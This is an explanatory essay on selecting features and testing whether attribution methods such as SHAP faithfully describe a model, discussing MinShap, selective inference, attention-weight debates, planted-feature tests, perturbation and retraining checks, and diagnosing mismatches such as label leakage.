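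MinShap relies on a condition called null monotonicity, under which a feature that adds nothing to some set also adds nothing to any larger set. The MinShap paper derives this condition from two assumptions, that the label doesn't cause any of the features and that no effects cancel out by coincidence, but the condition can fail even when both hold. Suppose a sensor reading combines a signal that drives the label with an unrelated disturbance, and the dataset records all three. The disturbance adds nothing by itself, but it becomes useful once the reading is known because it helps recover the signal. MinShap still correctly drops the disturbance, since it adds nothing when the signal is also known.

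In other cases, MinShap would drop features that the model needs. In the matching example, it would drop both coins and the 99% report because each has a minimum of zero. Each coin adds nothing alone, and the report adds nothing once both coins are known. In the alarm example, it would keep the battery but drop both switch columns, since each adds nothing once the other is known, and accuracy would fall to 60%. The assumption about coincidental cancellation excludes both cases, but an analyst can't easily tell from the data whether it holds. MinShap is designed to select strongly relevant features, which may not be enough for accurate predictions when some features are near-duplicates.

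### Testing features after choosing them

A selected feature may also be noise that scored well by chance. An ordinary significance test underestimates this risk if the analyst applies it to the selected features. With ten independent noise features, there is a 40% chance that at least one has a p-value below 0.05, and the selection step tends to pick that one.

In *Selective Inference for Shapley-Based Feature Selection in Nonlinear Regression Models*, Shida, Shiraishi and colleagues (November 2026) present a correction for testing features on the same data used to select them. They score each feature by how much it reduces a regression model's training loss, averaged over all subsets of the other features with Shapley weights, and select the top $k$. To test a selected feature, they work out which other values of the labels, along one line through the observed data, would have led to the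 same selection. The p-value compares the observed effect only with those cases, which accounts for the possibility that a noise feature was selected by chance.

The guarantee is exact for finite samples, but it requires independent, normally distributed noise with a known variance, and it covers one selected feature at a time. Their regression model makes the selection rule simple enough to analyse, and they note that random forests and neural networks would usually need approximate sampling. The computation also goes through every subset, which means 512 per feature with ten features and about 268 million with 29.

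The test doesn't resolve Fryer and colleagues' objection, because its null hypothesis is that the feature adds nothing to *any* subset of the other selected features. The second switch column adds a great deal when the first is absent, so it would be significant in a large enough dataset. Shida and colleagues' method protects against noise, not the redundancy that MinShap targets.

### A dementia risk score

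Recent applied work tends to combine SHAP with safeguards instead of just taking its top $k$ features. Kavaklı and Tek (2026), in *ITU-DESC*, built a dementia risk score in October 2026 from the records of about 500,000 volunteers in the UK Biobank health study, starting with 7,977 candidate features.

The researchers first set aside 50,041 people as a test set, so the leak in the fraud study could not occur. They filled in missing values with random draws from other people's values, to stop the model from learning who had skipped which test. They then computed SHAP values on validation folds, which avoids some of the bias in SHAP values computed on training rows, and discarded every feature that scored zero in all five folds. About 4,600 features remained, and BorutaSHAP compared them with their shuffled copies.

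Kavaklı and Tek ran the whole procedure ten times with different random draws for the missing values. Each run selected between 40 and 59 features. Kavaklı and Tek kept the 38 that appeared in at least eight runs, 29 of which appeared in all ten. Even with data on hundreds of thousands of people, a single run would have included features that depended on the draw. All ten runs used the same people, so a different sample might have changed the list further.

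The final CatBoost model had an average precision of 0.138 on the test set, compared with 0.118 for the best existing risk score and about 0.023 for random ranking. Kavaklı and Tek chose its features from a much larger pool than the older scores' fixed inputs, and they did not repeat the selection with Gini importance or information gain. The improvement is therefore evidence for the model as a whole, but it does not show whether another ranking would have chosen 38 features that predict just as well.

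## Whether agreement validates an attribution method

If a mercury thermometer and an electronic one both read 39°C, the patient almost certainly has a fever, because two such different instruments are unlikely to be wrong by the same amount. Analysts reason similarly about feature rankings. SHAP uses a model's outputs, while information gain uses the labels without any model. A model that predicts well must rely on informative features, so a correct ranking of the features it depends on should put those near the top. If the SHAP ranking matches the information gain ranking, SHAP has probably described the model correctly.

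This argument assumes that the two methods make independent errors, that the model is close to the best possible one, and that both methods measure the same thing.

SHAP and Gini importance from the same forest don't make independent errors, because both depend on its splits and can share its bias towards features with many values. Information gain's errors are closer to independent, but analysts usually compute it on the training rows. If a useless feature happens to match the labels in those rows, it gets a high information gain, and the model may use it, which gives it a high SHAP value too. Computing information gain on held-out rows avoids this shared error.

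Even an excellent model can fail to use an informative feature that duplicates another, and many models are poor. If a model has mostly learned noise, a faithful attribution should differ from information gain, so a close match would suggest that the attribution is wrong.

The assumption of a common target is the least realistic because SHAP and information gain, unlike two thermometers, measure different things. The constructed examples showed that even an exact attribution can rank features in the opposite order from information gain.

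A sham attribution method could ignore the model and return each feature's information gain. It would agree perfectly with information gain for every model, including one with random weights. Agreement with information gain therefore can't distinguish a faithful attribution from a method that describes only the data.

### How far a match should move the odds

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose faithful methods reach a rank correlation of 0.8 with information gain in 70% of cases, and unfaithful ones reach it in 60%. The second figure is plausible for a dataset with a few strong features and many useless ones. An analyst who starts with even odds and then observes a correlation of 0.8 should conclude

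$$P(\text{faithful}\mid\text{match})=\frac{0.7\times0.5}{0.7\times0.5+0.6\times0.5}\approx0.54$$

A correlation below 0.8 would lower the probability to 43%. Matches on five datasets would raise it to 68% if the results were independent, but a flawed method may well have the same flaw on every dataset.

If unfaithful methods reached 0.8 in only 10% of cases, a single match would raise the probability to 88%. The value of a match therefore depends mainly on how often an unfaithful method would produce one, which the rank-agreement studies described earlier did not measure.

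### The dispute over attention weights

Researchers in natural language processing have already debated agreement as a test. Many of their models use an attention mechanism, which gives each word a weight and takes a weighted average of the model's internal representations of the words. People often present these weights as an explanation of the prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that faithful weights should correlate with other measures of importance. They used a gradient score and the change in output after deleting the word.

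For a BiLSTM, a network that reads a text in both directions, the average Kendall's τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across the datasets and classes. For a simpler network that processes each word separately, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. The gradient and deletion scores generally agreed better with each other than either did with the BiLSTM's attention weights. Jain and Wallace warned that neither the gradient nor the deletion scores were a ground truth, and that how strong the correlation should be is subjective.

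They also shuffled the attention weights, or searched for very different ones, and found that the prediction often hardly changed. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, disputed this second experiment. They argued that the substitute weights did not come from a trained model, and that another possible explanation doesn't make the original one false. But they called the correlation experiments convincing.

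Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave the BiLSTM's attention weights to a simpler network that couldn't use a word's context. On hospital notes about diabetes, the simpler network's F-measure was 0.753 with these weights, compared with 0.404 with equal weights and 0.699 with weights it learned itself. This is good evidence that the attention weights pick out informative words, but weaker evidence that the BiLSTM relied on those words, since the sham method might pass the same test.

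In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) applied the agreement standard to the attribution methods themselves. They compared LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two versions of SHAP on five text datasets, using a BiLSTM and the more complex DistilBERT. The table gives the average Kendall's τ, excluding pairs in which one method is built on the other.

| Comparison | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
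|---|---|---|
| Attribution methods with each other | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Attention with attribution methods | 0.18 | 0.17 |

On DistilBERT, attention agreed with the attribution methods slightly better than those methods agreed with each other. Anyone who rejected attention for its low correlations would have to reject nearly all the attribution methods too.

The highest correlations were between methods that share an implementation. Grad-SHAP is based on integrated gradients, and the two had correlations of 0.39 to 0.55 on DistilBERT. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate SHAP values, but in different ways, and their correlations were only 0.04 to 0.18.

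In a longer paper, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), the same researchers add that several rankings may be equally faithful, and that rank correlation can miss an obvious similarity. In one film review, most of the methods highlighted the word "technically", yet the average correlation between rankings was 0.01 because the methods ordered the other words differently. The researchers conclude that without a known correct explanation, a rank correlation shows only whether two rankings are similar.

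Their case against using agreement as a standard is sound, but their data don't show that the methods are good, since low agreement could also mean that most of them are unfaithful to DistilBERT. The 2022 paper recommends checking whether explanations fit human intuition. This has a similar weakness, because a model may reach the right answer for reasons no person would think of.

Another way to improve the comparison is to measure information about the model's output instead of the label. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) compared attention with mutual information between the network's hidden states and its output, and found weighted Kendall correlations of 0.80 to 0.88 for three combinations of network and attention mechanism. An analyst with a table of data could similarly compute each feature's information gain about the model's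 predictions. Then the model's errors in predicting the labels couldn't cause a mismatch with SHAP. But a copy of a feature would score as high as the original even if the model ignored the copy, so this comparison still can't confirm which features the model uses.

### Planted features and hand-built models

A direct test of faithfulness needs a model whose dependence on its features is already known. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, create one by changing the training data:

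1. Replace every label with a coin flip, so that nothing in the original images predicts it.
2. Add an artefact, such as a watermark, to every image whose new label is positive.
3. Train a model. If its test accuracy is far above 50%, it must be using the artefact.
4. Measure what share of the total absolute attribution falls in the area where the artefact appears or would have appeared.

The area has to count even in images without the artefact, because a model can use its absence to predict a negative label.

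Zhou and colleagues trained 100 models on altered photographs of birds, and 70% of the models exceeded 95% accuracy. For those models, nearly all the attribution should have been in the altered area, but none of the five methods consistently put it there. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of its attribution in altered areas that covered 40% of the image. The methods often did better when the clue was the presence of a watermark than when it was the absence of one.

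They did the same with beer reviews, changing every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The model was over 97% accurate and had no other useful information, but it gave these words only 8.6% of its attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the text.

A test with a planted feature detects attribution methods that miss what the model uses. The sham method would pass this test, because the planted feature is the only informative one and so has the highest information gain. Detecting the sham method requires an informative feature that the model is known to ignore.

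*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tests attribution methods on small neural networks whose weights are set by hand, because a trained network might learn an equally accurate rule other than the intended one. In one network, some inputs add the same amount to the score of every class. They don't affect the predicted probabilities, so they should get no attribution. In another, a category determines how much weight a number gets, as when salary matters differently for the credit scores of younger and older clients. Lee and colleagues also used the tests to find an implementation discrepancy in a popular attribution library.

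An analyst could catch the sham method by building a model that uses only one of two identical columns. Interventional SHAP should give the unused column zero, whereas information gain is the same for both. Conditional SHAP is designed to divide the credit between them, so failing this test would not mean that its software was wrong. Passing such tests on a small network doesn't guarantee accurate attributions for a large one.

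### Changing the model or its inputs

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues ran sanity checks in which they randomised a model's weights or its training labels and examined how the attributions changed. Zhou and colleagues describe their method as complementary to these checks. Randomising the weights changes the model but not the data, so the sham method would return the same ranking as before and fail the check.

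A similar check for forests is to shuffle the output values stored in the leaves. This would change the predictions and the SHAP values but not Gini importance, which depends on the training labels at each split. A method that returned random numbers would also give different results after the shuffle, so the check can rule a method out but can't establish that it is faithful.

Perturbation tests change the inputs instead. Gajewski, Karczmarz and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Feature Importance Faithfulness for Tree Models*, add random noise to a set of features $S$ in a row $x$, which produces a new row $x'$, and measure how far the output moves:

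$$\mathrm{PG}^2(x,S)=E\bigl[(f(x')-f(x))^2\bigr]$$

To score a ranking, they compute this for its top feature, its top two, and so on, and take the average. If the ranking is good, the first few features change the output a lot. The score doesn't use the labels, and a feature that the model ignores adds nothing to it, however informative the feature is. Earlier tests of this kind estimated the average by sampling, but Gajewski and colleagues found a way to compute it exactly for tree models.

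The result depends on how much noise the tester adds. Suppose a model's output rises by 1 if $x_1$ is above zero and by 0.3 if $x_2$ is above zero, and a row has $x_1=0.5$ and $x_2=0.05$. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 almost never pushes $x_1$ below zero, so $x_1$ scores close to 0 and ranks below $x_2$, which scores 0.028. With a standard deviation of 1, $x_1$ scores 0.31 and ranks above $x_2$, which scores 0.043.

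Gajewski and colleagues also built a ranking by repeatedly adding the feature that raised $\mathrm{PG}^2$ most. For boosted trees on three datasets, its top feature matched TreeSHAP's for only 13% to 57% of rows, depending on the dataset and the noise. Their ranking beat TreeSHAP on their own metric in nearly every setting, as expected, since it was built to do well on that metric. When the researchers replaced the top features with random values from the data, the two rankings did about equally well on two datasets, and theirs did better on the third for smaller amounts of noise. TreeSHAP did better when they removed the top features and retrained the model.

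Such conflicts between tests are not always due to error. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that three established criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. One of them, sufficiency, is the fall in the model's score when only the chosen features remain, so a smaller fall is better. Another, comprehensiveness, is the fall when the chosen features are deleted, so a larger fall is better.

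Suppose a text contains the words A, B and C. The model's score is 0.1 for an empty text. It rises by 0.5 if A, B or both are present, and by 0.3 if C is present, so the full text scores 0.9.

| Chosen word | Score with only this word | Sufficiency | Score without this word | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

A is the better explanation by sufficiency, but C is better by comprehensiveness. Both criteria describe the model correctly, and they disagree because B can replace A.

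Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of an explanation has to justify the choice of test. Their case study is the notice in which US lenders must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. They find that the legal setting supports some choices in one bank's procedure for picking those reasons but does not settle others.

### SHAP on features inside a language model

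In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (October 2026) compared agreement between attribution methods with the effects of interventions. They used GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the model's internal activity as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. They trained two small models called probes, one linear and one a neural network, to predict from these features whether a film review was positive.

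They then applied SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method to the probes. To measure a feature's real effect, they changed its activity inside GPT-2 and recorded how much the model's preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful" shifted.

For the neural probe, the three methods had Spearman correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with each other across 116 features, but only 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of the measured effects. None of them reliably predicted the direction of the effects. For the linear probe, the three methods give identical scores by construction, so their perfect agreement is not an empirical result.

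Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods is not evidence of causal faithfulness, and their results support this. The results are much weaker evidence that SHAP is unfaithful, because the attributions explain the probe, while the effects were measured on GPT-2. SHAP could describe the probe perfectly and still not match those effects if the probe and GPT-2 use the features differently.

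Another problem is that they averaged the attributions with their signs, so positive and negative values could cancel. For the linear probe, the average is the feature's weight times the difference between its mean in the 2,000 sentences they explained and its mean in 100 background sentences. Both sets come from the same dataset, so this difference is mostly sampling error and its sign is close to random. That could explain why the averages failed to predict direction, while the probe's weights alone had a correlation of 0.41 with the signed effects. All three methods used the same background sentences, so some of their agreement may come from sharing this error.

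The study did examine a further complication caused by inactive features. Most features are inactive in any given sentence, and switching off an inactive feature has no effect. SHAP values for a single sentence reflect which features are active in it, but an average over all sentences can't. The table shows the average correlation with the size of the effects in 100 sentences, first for all the features compared and then for active ones only.

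| Probe | Features compared | SHAP for that sentence | SHAP averaged over sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | All | 0.41 | −0.27 |
| Linear | Active only | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Neural network | All | 0.35 | −0.22 |
| Neural network | Active only | 0.08 | 0.37 |

Single-sentence SHAP's large advantage disappeared when the comparison excluded inactive features, and for the neural probe it clearly reversed. Single-sentence SHAP still predicted the direction of the effects better.

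In a final test, the researchers edited sentences so that they knew what had changed the sentiment. When they added a positive or negative clause, SHAP distinguished the features whose activity had changed from randomly chosen ones with an AUC of 0.79. When they deleted a sentiment word, the AUC was 0.52, close to chance. Zhou and colleagues' image methods also performed poorly on missing watermarks.

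### Why remove-and-retrain tests partly measure the data

Removing features can produce inputs unlike any the model saw in training, so accuracy may fall because the inputs are unfamiliar rather than because information was lost. The remove-and-retrain check described earlier, known as ROAR, avoids this by training a new model on the altered data. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues object in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* that ROAR tests whether a method found *all* the features relevant to the task, which concerns the data.

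A faithful attribution can fail the retraining test if the original model missed some informative features or ignored redundant ones, because the retrained model then uses these to recover its accuracy. It can also fail because some informative features get negative attributions. Wings in a photograph of a bird, for example, may point more strongly to "aeroplane" and so get a negative attribution for "bird". If the test removes the highest attributions first, the wings stay in the picture and the new model can learn from them. A ranking by mean absolute SHAP avoids the problem with signs but not the other two.

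In Cai and colleagues' experiments on three image datasets, all three attribution methods did worse under ROAR than removing pixels at random. When they instead kept the 10% of pixels with the highest attributions and retrained, integrated gradients did best on every dataset. They prefer this test, and a variant that saves compute by retraining only the model's final layer, partly because the results match the theoretical expectation that integrated gradients should do best. Using that expectation to choose the test makes the results weaker evidence for integrated gradients. On a larger model called SwinT, though, integrated gradients did hardly better than random under the final-layer variant, so the variant's results can contradict the expectation.

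The effect of retraining may also explain Gajewski and colleagues' mixed results. They used the default TreeSHAP, which approximates conditional SHAP and so gives some credit for information in the data. That would help it in a retraining test and hurt it in a perturbation test, though they did not check this.

### Finding the cause of a mismatch

A mismatch can show where to look for a problem in the model or the data, but it can't show that an attribution method is wrong. The analyst should first check that the gap is larger than the variation between resamples and that both scores concern the same model. If SHAP and Gini importance from one forest differ, regrowing the forest with random splits will show whether masking is responsible. For SHAP and information gain, the most useful clue is which features changed rank and in which direction.

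| Cause | SHAP | Information gain | Next check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused informative feature | Low | High | Let a new model improve the predictions with this feature | Held-out loss falls |
| Redundancy | Low | High | The same, then retrain without the suspected substitute | No fall in loss, and SHAP rises after retraining |
| Interaction | High | Low | Shuffle the feature in held-out rows | Loss rises |
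| Overfitting | High | Low in held-out rows | The same | Loss stays about the same or falls |
| Label leakage | High | High | Repeat with data from another place or time | Information gain falls and SHAP does not |

In the earlier example, the probability is $0.5+0.3s_1+0.1s_3$ and $s_2$ is a copy of $s_1$. If a model outputs only $0.5+0.3s_1$, interventional SHAP gives zero to both $s_2$ and $s_3$, although both are informative and $s_2$ much more so. The mismatch is therefore larger for $s_2$, but using $s_2$ as well would not reduce the expected log loss, because it is redundant. The model should have learned $s_3$, which would reduce the expected log loss by 0.047 bits per row.

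In the opposite pattern, a feature has a high SHAP value but little information gain. In the earlier example with the probability $0.5+0.4s_1s_2+0.1s_3$, shuffling $s_1$ in held-out rows lowers the model's accuracy from 90% to 50%, so the model's use of it is justified. If the model had memorised noise in $s_1$, shuffling it would on average leave held-out accuracy unchanged or might improve it. To find which feature interacts with $s_1$, the analyst can recompute the information gain of $s_1$ separately for each value of the other features. The gain is zero over the whole dataset but 0.531 bits among rows with the same value of $s_2$. As before, the analyst has to compute information gain on held-out rows.

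Label leakage means that a feature reveals the label in the dataset but will be unavailable or no longer predict it when people use the model. It is the most dangerous of the five because it usually makes the rankings agree. Zhou and colleagues imagine X-rays from a general hospital and a cancer centre, where only the cancer centre prints a timestamp on its images. Suppose each supplies half the images, and 80% of the cancer centre's images show cancer, compared with 20% of the hospital's. A model that relies only on the timestamp predicts an 80% chance of cancer for images that have one and 20% for the rest. The timestamp has an information gain of 0.278 bits and a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.30, and it ranks near the top of both lists.

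Checking when and why each value was recorded may be enough to find the leak. Otherwise, the analyst can repeat the comparison on images from a third hospital, where half the images have a timestamp for reasons unrelated to cancer. The timestamp's information gain falls to zero, but its SHAP value stays at 0.30 because the model still uses it. The sham method would give the timestamp a score of zero on the new images, even though the model's use of it has become a problem there.
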